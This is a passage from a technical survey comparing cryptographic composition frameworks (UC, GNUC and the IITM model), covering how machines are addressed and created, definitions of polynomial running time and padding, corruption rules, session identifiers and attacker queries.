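An ordinary machine is created only when another machine calls it. The environment calls the machines at the top, and each machine calls its own subroutines, which keep its party ID and extend its path by one step. Every ordinary machine therefore has exactly one caller. Programs must also declare which other programs they may call, and the declarations must not form a cycle, so no program can call itself, even indirectly. UC's basic model has no such restriction, and a machine there can be its own subroutine.

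Alice's and Bob's orders machines are *peers* because they have the same session ID, but they cannot write to each other directly. They communicate through the attacker, who represents the network, or through an *ideal machine* that has the same session ID and acts as the trusted party. An ideal machine may write only to peers that have already written to it. Bob can therefore receive an order over the ideal channel only after his trading machine has called chan with the label "orders". In UC the arriving message could create his machine, whereas in GNUC the two trading programs must agree on the label beforehand.

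The attacker may write only to machines that have written to him first, so he can never create one. In the 2005 version of UC, he could create machines with any ID and any program. Hofheinz and Shoup point out that he could create a machine under the name of Alice's channel machine before she did, and then send Bob messages as Alice without taking over any of her machines. Alice's program would get an error when it tried to open its channel, but Bob would get no warning. The 2018 and 2020 versions prevent this attack.

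GNUC has no control function. Each program runs in a *sandbox*, a fixed outer layer that checks the program's own messages against the rules. Hofheinz and Shoup stress that the sandbox can check every rule locally. In UC, deciding whether an output should go to the environment can require a view of the whole system, as Canetti acknowledges. He defends the control function by arguing that it puts all restrictions in one place and that changing it gives other models of execution.

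If the environment calls a channel machine directly, the sandbox also replaces the caller's identity with trade:monday, the parent in the path. The channel program therefore cannot distinguish a standalone test from a run inside the trading system. In the basic test, the environment calls only one session, as in UC, and a separate theorem extends the result to many sessions.

Replacing the ideal chan with a real protocol means editing the library. The name chan gets a new text, and any subroutines that the new text calls get their own entries. The entry for trade and the IDs of the channel machines stay the same. A machine receives the ID of any machine that writes to it. That ID includes the program's name but not its text, so no wrapper is needed to hide the change. The edit changes both of Alice's channels at once because both run under the name chan.

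### The IITM model: tapes and CheckAddress

The IITM model does not give machines any built-in IDs. The designer lists a finite set of machines and connects two of them by giving each a tape with the same name. At most two machines in a system may share a tape name. An exclamation mark in front of a machine allows any number of copies of it, so the trading system is

!trade | !chan

All copies of chan receive their messages from trade on the same tape. Every machine contains a routine called CheckAddress, used to decide which copy gets a message, which must be deterministic and run in polynomial time. The existing copies run CheckAddress on the message in the order they were created, until one accepts it. A copy that rejects the message returns to its previous state. If all of them reject it, the model creates a new copy, which also runs CheckAddress. If the new copy rejects the message too,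 the model deletes that copy, and the environment runs next.

The designer decides what CheckAddress looks for. Rausch and colleagues give a version that imitates UC's addresses. Each message starts with the identity of its recipient, and a copy accepts the message if it has no identity yet or if its stored identity matches. Suppose Alice's trading machine sends a message that starts with (Alice, orders). No copy of chan exists yet, so a new one accepts the message and stores that identity. The next message starts with (Alice, invoices). The first copy rejects it, and a new second copy accepts it. From then on, the first copy accepts every message for (Alice, orders), and the second accepts every message for (Alice, invoices). Küsters's *Simulation-Based Security with Inexhaustible Interactive Turing Machines* describes such prefixes as creating an unbounded number of virtual channels.

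CheckAddress and UC's option of addressing a message by a condition both deliver the message to the oldest machine that fits. In UC, the sender supplies the condition, which can match machines running any program. In the IITM model, the condition is part of the receiving program and can match only copies of that program.

Any machine with a tape to another, including the attacker, can create a new copy of it. To prevent the attacker from doing so, a designer can program the machine to ignore network messages until it has received something from another protocol machine or the environment. Rausch and colleagues use this method to reproduce UC's ban.

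The receiver can identify which of its tapes a message arrived on, and therefore which program is at the other end, but not which copy of that program wrote the message. If Bob's channel machine must be able to tell that an order came from Alice's session, the sending copy must include its identity in the message, and the designer must ensure that this identity is correct.

A program cannot read the names of its tapes, so the designer can disconnect the ideal chan from trade and connect the real one instead without changing any other program. Rausch and colleagues also show how to replace only some sessions. Under certain conditions, the orders sessions can move to a separate set of machines that run the same code, and the designer can then replace each set with a different protocol. They suggest doing this for an ideal signature service when some keys should use one signature scheme and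 the rest another.

The IITM model's general security notion lets the environment use all sessions at the same time. A second theorem shows that testing a single session is enough if the sessions share nothing.

### One signing key for both channels

In practice, Alice would sign the messages of both channels with one long-term key, so both of her channel machines must call the same signing machine.

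UC's basic model allows sessions to share a signing machine, but its composition theorem covers only protocols that are *subroutine respecting*. The inner machines of such a protocol exchange inputs and outputs only within their own session, which rules out the shared signing machine. A machine can still have several callers within one session. This is common in UC, because an ideal functionality is a subroutine that all parties to the session call.

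In GNUC the signing machine can have only one caller. Hofheinz and Shoup solve this with a container, a single machine that runs Alice's trading program and both channel programs as virtual machines. The container intercepts the programs' requests for signatures and passes them to one signing machine. Hofheinz and Shoup consider this close to how people build such software. They left out general support for several callers for simplicity and because they think GNUC is expressive enough without it. A framework that lets several callers share a subroutine also needs a rule for which callers count as corrupted when the attacker takes over the subroutine.

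The IITM model requires only a different CheckAddress routine. If the signing machine's routine checks the party name and ignores the session, one copy of the machine accepts all of Alice's requests. That copy includes the session in each reply, and the channel machines' routines use it to direct the reply to the right channel. The main composition theorem still applies, but the shortcut of proving security for a single session does not, because the two channels now share a key. The designer has to prove the channel protocol secure for all sessions together.

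### Programs written during a run

Of the three models, only UC lets a machine write a new program and start it as a separate machine. Canetti gives the example of code that a computer downloads and runs. He acknowledges that named channels are clean and make it easy to split a system into parts and reconnect them, but objects that they leave out systems whose make-up changes during the run, senders with partial knowledge of the recipient, and the work of addressing messages.

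Küsters acknowledged from the start that Canetti's machines can generate code and his cannot, and called the two models orthogonal. Rausch and colleagues later removed most of this difference with a universal machine, an interpreter that runs the program contained in its identity. If Alice's trading program writes a new program c, it can run c by sending a message to the copy of the interpreter with the identity (Alice, monday, c). A finite list of machines can therefore run an unlimited number of programs.

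The difference matters little for existing proofs. According to Rausch and colleagues, almost all published UC protocols use a set of programs that is fixed in advance. A corrupted party could start machines with other programs, but this doesn't help the attacker, who could run the same programs himself.

### How much a name should reveal

Hofheinz and Shoup call the choice between a library and explicit code mainly a matter of taste, though they think libraries are closer to how people design and deploy protocols. They do not treat the link between a machine's ID and its program as a matter of taste. Their counterexample to the 2005 composition theorem relies on an attacker who cannot tell from a machine's ID which program it runs. They argue that any repair must let the attacker work out the whole chain of calls above a machine, and that the result would look much like GNUC.

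UC provides the same information differently. In the 2020 version, a machine that writes to the attacker reveals its code, and every session must let the attacker ask whether a given extended identity belongs to it. Sessions usually do this with a *directory machine* that keeps track of their members. UC's standard wrapper also gives subroutines session IDs that begin with the ID of the top-level session, as monday-orders does. So the prediction was partly right, although the prefix does not record who called whom, and UC does not require the prefix. Canetti calls GNUC's paths a convenient convention in many cases but rather limiting in others, and says UC's main properties hold without them. Hofheinz and Shoup answer the objection that paths are restrictive by saying that a path describes a logical structure for the analysis, which can differ from the software on a real computer, and that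 a container can run programs with other naming schemes inside it.

UC's directory can reveal secrets to the attacker. Suppose Alice's trading program starts a local logging machine only if her order is "buy", and this machine never uses the network. In UC the attacker can ask whether the logging machine exists and so learn the order. In GNUC he can contact only machines that have written to him, and in the IITM model he cannot detect a machine that has no network tape. Rausch and colleagues warn that a simulator may be unable to answer such queries when the existence of a machine depends on a secret.

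| | UC (2020) | GNUC | IITM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a machine's program comes from | The creator writes it into the address | The library, looked up by the last name in the path | The designer's fixed list of machines |
| Who may create machines | The environment and protocol machines, but not the attacker | The environment and protocol machines, but not the attacker | Anyone with a tape to the machine, including the attacker |
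| What the receiver learns about the sender | Code, party ID and session ID, except from the attacker; the wrapper disguises replaced code | Party ID and path, but not the program text; the sandbox disguises the environment | Which tape the message arrived on, plus whatever the sender includes |
| What the attacker learns | The extended identity of machines that write to him, and whether any identity he asks about is in a session | The ID, with its full path, of machines that write to him | What machines write on network tapes |
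| Code generated during a run | Yes | No, the library is fixed | Only through a universal machine |
| Subroutines with several callers | Yes, but the composition theorem requires them to stay within one session | No, a container replaces them | Yes |
| How one protocol replaces another | A wrapper redirects calls during the run | An edit to the library | Reconnecting a tape |

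## What counts as polynomial time in an interactive system

A system whose machines create and call one another needs a limit on its total running time, because the composition proof runs most of the system inside a single environment. An environment that could take exponentially many steps could try every key.

A program ordinarily counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of its input. Applying this rule to each machine in an interactive system does not bound the running time of the whole system. Suppose two machines answer every message with one twice as long. Each is efficient on its own because it takes time proportional to what it reads. But if the first message has 128 bits, the 20th reply has 134,217,728 bits and the 121st has 2¹²⁸. Two machines that return every message unchanged also run forever, even though their messages never grow.

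Stopping the whole system after some polynomial number of steps does not work, and Küsters reports that Canetti and Hofheinz's group both saw why. Suppose a real service takes 100 steps per request, its ideal counterpart takes 10, and the system stops after a million steps. Ignoring the environment's own steps, the real service answers 10,000 requests and the ideal one 100,000. Even if every answer is perfect, an environment that sends 50,000 requests can tell the two apart, because only the ideal service answers them all.

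### A fixed number of steps for each machine

RSIM and the 2001 version of UC gave each machine M a polynomial p_M and required that

steps of M in the whole run ≤ p_M(k),

where k is the security parameter. A fixed list of such machines takes at most the sum of their bounds, which is again polynomial, so composition causes no difficulty.

A running-time bound that depends only on the security parameter k causes problems for services that answer requests. Suppose the ideal functionality for public-key encryption, a single machine that serves everyone, can run for at most k² steps, or 16,384 steps for k = 128. The environment sends it 16,384 nonsense requests in Carol's name. Rejecting a request takes at least one step, so the functionality halts. The environment then has Alice encrypt "buy" and gets no answer. In the real system, Alice's machine never receives Carol's requests, so it encrypts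 under Bob's public key and answers. The environment can therefore tell the two systems apart. A larger polynomial doesn't help, because the environment can send more requests. Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Unruh use an argument of this kind in *Polynomial Runtime in Simulatability Definitions* to conclude that no real protocol can realize the encryption and signature functionalities of 2001 without help from other ideal functionalities.

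The environment can also exhaust the simulator's running time. In UC, the environment may depend on the simulator, so it can send junk messages until the simulator halts. After that, the ideal system has to look like the real one without the simulator's help.

Küsters gives an example in which the limit on running time separates two definitions that ought to agree. In it, the ideal counterpart of an arbitrary protocol sends the same network messages with every bit flipped. The two are equally secure, since a simulator only has to flip the bits back. Universal simulatability lets the simulator depend on the attacker, so it can have enough steps to serve that attacker. Black-box simulatability requires one simulator for all attackers, and some attacker will always keep running after that simulator has used up its steps.

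RSIM's length functions partly solve the problem by letting a machine ignore a port without using running time. Datta and colleagues generalized them to *guards*, which can also reject or modify incoming messages without using the machine's running time. Hofheinz and colleagues object that the designer must still fix in advance how much work a service will ever do, such as the number of messages a secure channel will carry. They also doubt that selective blocking is always realistic, since someone on a dial-in Internet connection may be unable to block one sender while still receiving messages from another. A fixed limit also undermines definitions of fair delivery, because an attacker that has halted cannot deliver anything.

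Another proposal limited the running time of each activation of a machine and considered only environments that keep the total run polynomial. But some functionalities and attackers keep sending each other messages forever. No environment qualifies in those cases, so the security definition holds trivially.

### Time that callers pay for

The 2005 version of UC tied a machine's running time to its input. Hofheinz and Shoup summarize the rule, leaving out some details, as

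steps of M ≤ p(n_in − n_out),

where n_in is the length of the input M has received from its callers and n_out is the length of the input it has passed to its subroutines. The attacker counts as a subroutine of the environment.

Input that a machine passes on now no longer counts toward its own time limit. Suppose the environment gives Alice's trading program 1,000 bits, the program passes 400 of them to a channel machine, and the channel machine passes 100 to a signing machine. The differences between what each machine receives and what it passes on are 600, 300 and 100, which add up to the original 1,000 because whatever one machine passes on, another receives. With p(n) = n², the three machines together take at most 360,000 + 90,000 + 10,000 = 460,000 steps, which is below 1,000² = 1,000,000. The same bound holds for any number of machines and any p of the form c·nᵈ, so the system's running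 time is polynomial in the input the environment supplies.

Counting only input from a machine's caller causes difficulty because messages often arrive from subroutines. Suppose Alice sends Bob a file of a million bits over an ideal secure channel. Bob's machine has 128 bits of input from its caller, and its bound is n², which allows 16,384 steps. The file arrives as output from a subroutine, so it does not count as input. At one bit per step, the machine reads less than 2% of the file and stops. A bound of n³ would allow 2,097,152 steps, enough for this file but not for one of three million bits. Whatever polynomial the designer picks, Alice's caller can supply a file too long for Bob's machine to read.

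Bob's caller must therefore give his machine *padding*, meaningless extra input that increases its allowed running time. With the bound n², 1,000 bits are enough for the file, so the caller adds 872 bits to the 128. It must do this before the file arrives, so it has to guess the file's length. An attacker who floods Bob's machine with junk also makes padding necessary, because reading junk takes steps.

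Padding also affects specifications. Suppose an auction protocol calls three subroutines that each need 128 bits of input. Each party then needs at least 384 bits before it can do any work of its own. The ideal auction must accept the same padding, because the environment has to see the same interface in both cases. Another implementation with ten subroutines would need 1,280 bits. Hofheinz and Shoup conclude that the specification of an ideal task has to depend on the resources its implementations need. They add that many, if not most, protocols designed for this version of UC leave the padding out. The designers evidently did not think security depended on it, so the objection concerns the model more than the protocols.

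Hofheinz and Shoup also object that the difference n_in − n_out depends on how the data is encoded. Suppose a machine receives the number 1,000,000 and passes an eight-symbol label to a subroutine. In binary the number has 20 digits, and the difference is 12. In decimal it has 7, and the difference is −1, so the machine cannot make the call. In ordinary complexity theory, switching between the two notations changes the input length only by a constant factor, so efficient algorithms remain efficient.

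### The relay that runs out of steps

The rule also undermined a theorem used in most UC proofs, that it is enough to construct a simulator for the dummy adversary. The theorem's proof moves the attacker A into the environment and replaces it with the dummy adversary, which only relays messages. This is not supposed to change what the environment observes.

Suppose A has 128 bits of input and the bound n³, while the relay has the bound n². The protocol sends a network message of a million bits. A can read it within its 2,097,152 steps and tell the environment whether the last bit is 1. Once A is moved into the environment, the message goes to the relay instead. If the relay also has 128 bits of input, it has only 16,384 steps and stops before it reaches the last bit, so A cannot report that bit. Giving the relay a larger polynomial does not help, because some other attacker has a larger one.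 To get the whole message forwarded, the environment would have to give the relay padding as extra input, which A never needed.

This gap in the proof does not by itself make the 2005 theorem false, but Hofheinz and Shoup state that running-time problems do, and they credit the counterexample to *Polynomial Runtime and Composability* (Hofheinz, Unruh and Müller-Quade, 2009). Because the proof of the composition theorem relies on the dummy adversary, they count this as a second fundamental problem with that theorem, separate from the attacker's inability to tell which program a machine runs.

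An earlier draft from January 2005 let a machine's running time grow with the messages on all its tapes, so Bob would not have needed the padding. Küsters reports that Canetti's proofs relating the security notions in that draft were flawed.

### Reactive polynomial time

Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Unruh had meanwhile taken a different approach in RSIM. They let the user run forever, limiting its time in each activation to a polynomial in k and the length of everything it had received so far, but compared the real and ideal systems only on polynomially long initial segments of what the user sees. A user might eventually compute long enough to break the encryption, but not within such a segment.

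They allowed the attacker time polynomial in the total length of the messages it exchanged with the user. If they had counted only messages from the user to the attacker, an attacker that only relays messages might not have had time to pass a long protocol message up to the user. If they had counted only messages from the attacker to the user, this relay might not have had time to pass a long message from the user down to the protocol.

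The 2009 paper brought the idea to UC as *reactive polynomial time*. A protocol π has this property if

∀E ∃p : Pr[T(π, D, E) > p(k)] is negligible in k,

where D is the dummy adversary, T is the number of steps of the whole system, and E ranges over environments that respect a polynomial time limit of their own whatever system they face. Individual machines have no limit. The two machines that double each other's messages fail the test, because any environment that starts them sets off an exponential run. Bob's machine passes without padding. If the environment gives Alice a file of k³ bits, Bob needs about k³ steps to read it, and the polynomial p may depend on the environment.

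Hofheinz and colleagues describe the notion as accepting all intuitively feasible protocols and attacks, and only those. The price is that two efficient protocols can form an inefficient one. Hofheinz and Shoup give an example with three small programs:

- The ideal subroutine is a relay. It passes messages from its caller to the attacker and messages from the attacker to its caller.
- The real subroutine immediately returns every message to its caller.
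- The outer protocol sends its first message to the subroutine, and then sends back whatever the subroutine returns.

The outer protocol, the relay and the real subroutine are each efficient. The real subroutine returns every message it receives. It emulates the relay, because a simulator can return every message it gets from the relay, so the outer protocol sees the same thing in both cases. With the relay, each round of the outer protocol passes through the attacker, so under the dummy adversary the environment has to send a message for each round. With the real subroutine, the outer protocol and the subroutine pass the first message back and forth forever.

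A composition theorem for reactive polynomial time therefore has to assume that the composed protocol is efficient. Hofheinz and Shoup complain that designers must generally redo the running-time analysis each time they use the theorem, which defeats part of the purpose of modular design.

### Flow in GNUC

GNUC keeps the idea of bounding the whole protocol and adds a restriction that rules out the endless exchange. Hofheinz and Shoup measure *flow*, the total length of the messages that pass from one part of the system to another. Write f_EP for the flow from the environment to the protocol, f_EA for the flow from the environment to the attacker, and f_AP for the flow from the attacker to the protocol. A protocol is polynomial-time if there is a polynomial p such that, with the dummy adversary and every well-behaved environment,

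steps of all protocol machines ≤ p(f_EP + f_EA)

except with negligible probability. Here p depends only on the protocol. Alice's file counts towards f_EP, so Bob's machine can read it.

A *well-behaved* environment may take time polynomial in the length of everything it receives, but the total length of what it sends must be polynomial in k. Hofheinz and Shoup prefer this to an environment with a fixed time limit. A long enough message could overwhelm such an environment, so it is hard to construct without special assumptions about machines.

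Since p is the same for all environments, a protocol that is efficient in one session is efficient in many. One can choose p so that p(a + b) ≥ p(a) + p(b). If m sessions together exceed the time bound that p gives for their total flow, then at least one of them exceeds the bound for its own flow. An environment can guess which session this will be, run the others inside itself, and stop as soon as any of those exceeds its bound. It guesses right with probability about 1/m, so it would find a single session that exceeds its bound, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol is efficient in one session.

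Attackers have to satisfy two conditions, again except with negligible probability. The steps of the attacker and the protocol together must be at most a polynomial in f_EP + f_EA, and the attacker must be *flow-bounded*, which means

f_AP ≤ q(f_EA)

for some polynomial q. The simulator in the example above violates the second condition. It sends messages to the relay although the environment has sent it none. In GNUC, then, the message-returning subroutine does not emulate the relay, and the composition theorem does not apply to it. Where the theorem does apply, its conclusion includes the efficiency of the composed protocol.

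Hofheinz and Shoup argue that the condition does not exclude real attacks, because an attack's whole logic can go in the environment, with only the dummy adversary left outside. The dummy adversary is always flow-bounded because it sends the protocol only what the environment tells it to. The condition does make simulators harder to write. Suppose the environment lets the attacker take over Alice's machine by sending the machine a message, and the machine then notifies the attacker. The attacker may need to respond with orders to Alice's subroutines, but it has received nothing from the environment, so each order would break the flow bound.

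GNUC therefore allows *invitations*. A machine can invite the attacker to send it one specific message, and the attacker can likewise invite the environment. Invited messages do not count as flow, so they don't violate the flow bound or increase the allowed running time. The protocol designer has to check that these messages cannot cause too much computation. When the finished protocol goes into use, the designer can remove the invitations without harming security.

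Some ideal functionalities need a further adjustment. To deliver a message over GNUC's ideal authenticated channel, the attacker must send the functionality the complete message, even though the functionality has already stored it. This repetition creates flow proportional to the message's length, which keeps simulators for larger protocols within their bounds. It is a kind of padding too, but it is built into the ideal functionality, and a simulator for a reasonable protocol already has the message. Hofheinz and Shoup found that real protocols rarely need changes, and those changes are small.

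### Import tokens in UC 2020

Canetti kept the budget of 2005 but changed the currency. In the 2020 version, as Rausch and colleagues describe it, a message can carry a number called *import*, which entitles the recipient to running time. A machine must satisfy

steps of M ≤ p(import received − import sent),

and any program it starts must satisfy the same bound with the same p. A machine may run only while it holds at least k units. The environment starts with as many units as its external input has symbols, a number at most polynomial in k, and no machine can create more.

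The sum from the 2005 version still shows that the whole system is efficient, but the padding is now short. Bob's machine again needs 1,000 units under the bound n² and holds 128, and the missing 872 fit in a ten-bit field because import is a binary number. Alice's caller can attach enough import to the file for the channel to do its own work and pass 872 units to Bob's machine along with the file. Nobody has to guess the file's length beforehand, though the channel's designer must still specify who passes how much to whom. The notation for ordinary data no longer affects the bound, since the difference counts units and not symbols.

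The attacker also needs import to take steps. Suppose the environment gave the protocol 10,000 units of import and the simulator 128. The protocol could then do far more work than the simulator could imitate, and emulation would fail for reasons unrelated to security. UC 2020 therefore considers only *balanced* environments, which give the attacker at least as much import as they give in total to the top-level machines of the tested session. Protocol machines cannot give the attacker more, because their messages to it carry no import.

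### The IITM model

An inexhaustible interactive Turing machine never runs out of steps. In Küsters's 2006 version, a machine could take time polynomial in k, the current message and its memory each time it ran, so it could always read what it received and discard junk. To bound the system's total running time, Küsters labelled each input tape *enriching* or *consuming*. A machine's memory and total output had to stay polynomial in k plus the length of its input on enriching tapes. Enriching tapes could not connect machines in a cycle, so two machines could not enlarge each other's messages indefinitely. Hofheinz and Shoup judged that this rule still shared many of UC's padding problems.

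The 2020 journal version, *The IITM model*, dropped the labels and adopted a rule derived from reactive polynomial time. An environment must have a polynomial time bound that holds whatever it connects to. A protocol P is *environmentally bounded* if

∀E ∃p : Pr[steps of P when it runs with E > p(k + |a|)] is negligible in k,

where |a| is the length of an external input a. The bound covers the main computation but not CheckAddress, which has its own limit.

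Under this rule, Bob's machine needs no padding and the designer does not have to track budgets. Rausch and colleagues note that the rule admits natural protocols that UC cannot express and, if time-lock puzzles exist, simulators that UC's rule forbids. But the message-returning subroutine and its caller are each environmentally bounded, and their combination still runs forever. The designer therefore has to check that the composed protocol is efficient, as with reactive polynomial time.

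*The IITM model* also examines a strict version without the exception for negligible probabilities and finds that composition, the transitivity of emulation and the sufficiency of the dummy adversary all fail. Such exceptions can arise because emulation lets a real protocol differ from its ideal version in rare runs, for instance when an attacker guesses a key. A caller may then receive a message that sends it into a loop.

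### Padding, encoding and composition

| Definition | Bound | Is padding needed? | Does the encoding of data matter? | Is a composed protocol automatically efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early UC and RSIM | Each machine: p(k) | No, but services must limit their number of requests | No | Yes, for a fixed list of machines |
| UC (2005) | Each machine: p(input received − input passed on) | Yes, as long strings | Yes | Yes |
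| Reactive polynomial time | Whole system: polynomial for each environment | No | No | No |
| GNUC | Whole protocol: p(flow from the environment) | Rarely, mostly in ideal functionalities | No | Yes |
| UC (2020) | Each machine: p(import received − import sent) | Yes, as short numbers | No | Yes, though machines may run out of import |
| IITM model (2020) | Whole protocol: polynomial for each environment | No | No | No |

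The padding column and the last column conflict, as the message-returning subroutine shows. If machines may react to any incoming message without receiving a runtime budget for it, that subroutine and its caller are both legitimate programs, but together they never stop. A framework can then leave the designer to check that the composed protocol is efficient, require a runtime budget for each step, or, like GNUC, restrict the simulators that can justify replacing a subroutine. Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Unruh regarded the loss of automatic efficiency as a "necessary evil" of any definition that matches intuition. They constructed two protocols that seem efficient by any standard but compose to one that is clearly inefficient. GNUC avoids this only by rejecting some emulations that look harmless when one considers the subroutine alone.

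Budgets also affect what counts as an attack. A machine with a budget eventually stops, and an environment may be able to count its activations before it does. Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Unruh observed that an environment in Canetti's January 2005 model could distinguish two protocols on this basis, whereas their own model ignored such denial-of-service effects. Real servers also fail under load, which is a reason to count these effects as attacks, but a machine's limit in the model depends on a polynomial that the designer chose for the proof, and a real server's limit does not.

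Some of Canetti's other work does not count input against a machine's running time. *Compositional Security for Task-PIOAs*, by Canetti, Cheung and colleagues, models systems as probabilistic automata. Each step must take time polynomial in k, but an automaton may take any number of steps. The number is limited only when two systems are compared. Roughly, for every polynomial q₁ there must be a polynomial q₂ such that whatever the first system does in q₁(k) steps, the second can match in q₂(k) steps, with nearly the same probability that the environment accepts. Canetti and colleagues point out that a relay then needs no special mechanism and that machines cannot create running time for one another by sending messages. They think separating the time per step from the number of steps particularly suits long-lived protocols, where the work a machine can do in an hour is separate from how many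 years it runs. Constructive cryptography goes further and does not fix a notion of efficiency.

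## Corruption, session identifiers and the iUC template

In the frameworks, an attacker taking over a computer is called *corruption*. It usually starts when the attacker sends a machine a special message. The machine then hands over its memory, and from that point the attacker decides what the machine sends. In the weaker *passive* form, the attacker only reads the memory. Corruption is *static* if the attacker must choose which machines to corrupt at the start, and *adaptive* or *dynamic* if the attacker can choose them during the run.

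The real and the ideal system must agree on who is corrupted. Otherwise, the simulator could corrupt every party in the ideal system, learn all inputs, dictate all outputs, and so imitate any attack on any protocol. The 2005 version of UC therefore let the attacker corrupt a machine only after the environment had authorized the corruption by naming that machine's ID.

Hofheinz and Shoup use an auction to show where this rule fails. In their example, Alice sends her sealed bid to an auctioneer over a secure channel. She has two machines, an auction machine and a channel machine that is its subroutine. The ideal auction has only one machine for Alice because a specification doesn't need to include channels.

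The environment can give Alice a random bid between 1 and 1,000, authorize the corruption of her channel machine and ask the attacker for the bid. In the real system, the attacker reads it from the channel machine. In the ideal system, there is no channel machine to corrupt, and the authorization does not cover Alice's ideal auction machine. The simulator can only guess the bid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the environment's advantage is 0.999. The real attacker could also have replaced the bid. He can effectively act as Alice, but under the 2005 rules she still counts as honest.

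Hofheinz and Shoup conclude that many, if not most, typical security claims in the literature are false under a literal reading of the 2005 rules, and they attribute this to the rules rather than the protocols.

The attacker did not need to corrupt anything, since UC 2005 let him create a machine under the name of Alice's channel machine before she did. This worked because ideal channels identified their users by machine ID and had no information about which programs those machines ran. Showing the receiver the sender's program would not have been enough. The attacker could leave the channel program genuine and create a false auction machine to call it, and the channel would then deliver a forged bid. To rule this out, the receiver has to know the whole chain of callers, which GNUC records in its paths.

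### Which machines count as corrupted

GNUC requires that a machine with a corrupted subroutine is itself corrupted. It enforces this from the top down, with a machine becoming corrupted when its caller sends it a "corrupt" message. The environment must therefore corrupt Alice's auction machine first. The attacker then controls that machine and can use it to corrupt the channel machine below. Because Alice's auction machine has a counterpart in the ideal auction, the simulator may corrupt that counterpart, read the bid and submit a different one.

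Subroutines with several callers complicate the principle. Suppose Alice's auction machine has two channel machines that share one signing machine. The attacker corrupts the auction machine, the first channel and the signing machine, in that order. He can now use the signing key to forge messages on the second channel, so that channel should count as corrupted too. The 2005 rules did not address this case. Hofheinz and Shoup would require the attacker to corrupt all callers of a shared subroutine first. GNUC avoids the problem by replacing shared subroutines with a container whose programs are all corrupted together.

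GNUC handles static corruption by having an algorithm draw, at the start of the run, a list of the IDs that the attacker may corrupt. Machines whose IDs are not on the list refuse corruption requests. A protocol that is secure under GNUC's ordinary definition is also secure with any efficient algorithm for drawing the list.

RSIM has no rule that ties a machine's corruption status to that of its subroutines, and the IITM model leaves corruption entirely to the program the designer writes. Hofheinz and Shoup criticize the IITM model for this because nobody had established conventions for corruption when they wrote.

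They also complained that some authors corrupted whole parties in UC although the 2005 version did not define this. Later versions do define it, as a convention on top of the basic model. Each machine that the attacker takes over notifies a special machine in its session, which the environment can ask for a list of corruptions. The protocol designer chooses how much of each identity goes on the list.

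If the list contains complete machine identities, Alice's channel machine again needs a counterpart in the ideal system. If it contains only party IDs, corrupting any of Alice's machines produces the same entry, "Alice", and the simulator may respond by corrupting Alice in the ideal auction. All machines with the same party ID then behave like programs on one physical computer. A designer can also include part of the chain of callers, which comes close to GNUC's rule. UC thus lets each designer choose the convention, while GNUC fixes one for everyone. This allows finer distinctions, but a reader has to check the convention before comparing two results.

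### Parties that have not agreed on a session ID

The composition theorems of UC and GNUC rely on session IDs to keep sessions apart, so Alice and Bob must agree on a unique ID before the main protocol begins. They could exchange random numbers in an extra round of messages, or one of them could choose the ID and send it to the other.

Küsters and Tuengerthal (2011), in *Composition Theorems Without Pre-Established Session Identifiers*, observe that existing protocols typically do neither, at least not explicitly and not in the way the theorems require. Their case studies include protocols that protect web traffic (SSL/TLS), remote logins (SSH) and wireless networks (IEEE 802.11i).

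A key exchange protocol from the ISO/IEC 9798-3 standard, the main example in *iUC*, is short enough to show the difficulty. Alice picks a secret random number x and sends Bob her name and gˣ, where g is a public element of a group in which recovering x from gˣ is believed to be infeasible. Bob picks y and replies with his name, gʸ and his signature on gˣ, gʸ and Alice's name. Alice returns her signature on gʸ, gˣ and Bob's name. Both can now compute the key gˣʸ, Alice by raising gʸ to the power x and Bob by raising gˣ to the power y.

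None of the messages contains a session ID. Alice's computer might call this run number 7, and Bob's might call it number 3012. Each computer uses its number only to route incoming messages to the right program. Under the conventions of UC and GNUC, machines with the IDs 7 and 3012 belong to different sessions.

A security proof may miss real attacks if the model adds a shared session ID that the real protocol does not use. Suppose Alice signs the order "buy 100 shares, to Bob" and sends it on Monday, and an attacker resends a copy on Tuesday. In a model where every session is separate and has its own signing key, Bob rejects the copy. If Alice has one long-term key, as she would in practice, Bob accepts it and buys again. Putting the session ID inside each signed message prevents this, but a proof for the changed protocol does not cover the one that people have installed. Küsters and Tuengerthal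 accept that shared session IDs are a good design principle, and *iUC* reports their finding that some natural protocols are insecure with locally chosen IDs but become secure once the parties share a unique one.

Their alternative consists of a universal composition theorem and a theorem for shared keys, neither of which assumes an ID agreed on in advance. The shared component in the second theorem is an ideal functionality that offers encryption, signatures, message authentication codes and key derivation, roughly the tools that a protocol such as TLS uses.

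*iUC* specifies ideal key exchange without shared IDs. It uses a single machine to serve all runs of all parties, because nobody can tell at the start which runs will be paired. Later, the simulator declares, for example, that Alice's run 7 and Bob's run 3012 belong together. The machine accepts the pairing only if it meets certain restrictions, which ensure, among other things, that the parties authenticate each other. If both are honest, the machine gives them the same random key and hides it from the attacker.

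This freedom makes the designer's proof harder. Because the sessions share signing keys, *iUC* has to prove the ISO protocol secure for arbitrarily many sessions at once.

A UC designer could imitate the approach by running all sessions inside one machine with its own internal numbering. But a trading program that follows the usual conventions has many sessions, and they would all call this one machine. This would violate a condition of the UC and GNUC composition theorems, which require different sessions to have separate subroutines.

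### Questions the attacker may leave unanswered

Corruption also exposed a fault in how protocol machines and attackers communicate. A new machine typically asks the attacker whether to corrupt it. An ideal signature functionality often asks the attacker for the keys and algorithms to use, since its specification does not depend on a particular scheme. These *urgent requests* exist only in the model, not on a real network, and designers tend to write their specifications as if the attacker answered at once.

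In the original frameworks the attacker may answer late or never, and he may activate other machines in the meantime. Consider an ideal functionality for verifying signatures that works as follows:

- It receives a message and a signature that Alice supposedly made.
- It asks the attacker whether the signature is valid.
- If Alice is honest and never signed the message, it rejects the signature whatever the attacker answered. Otherwise it follows his answer.

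Suppose Alice is honest and did not sign the message. The attacker receives the verification query and corrupts Alice before answering "valid". When the functionality reaches its third step, Alice is no longer honest, so it accepts the forgery. Real verification is a local computation, so the attacker could not interrupt it.

The obvious repairs create new problems. Suppose the functionality ignores all other messages while it waits for an answer, and the real protocol has separate machines for Alice and Bob, each of which starts by sending the attacker a question. The environment activates Alice's machine, receives its question and, without answering, activates Bob's machine. In the real system, Bob's machine now sends its own question. In the ideal system, the functionality is still waiting, so it drops the message for Bob. The simulator receives no signal that Bob's machine was activated,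 so it cannot produce the question, and the environment can tell the systems apart.

Putting Bob's message in a queue fails for the same reason. It also creates a backlog, since a machine can send only one message each time it runs. If new requests keep arriving, the functionality never clears it.

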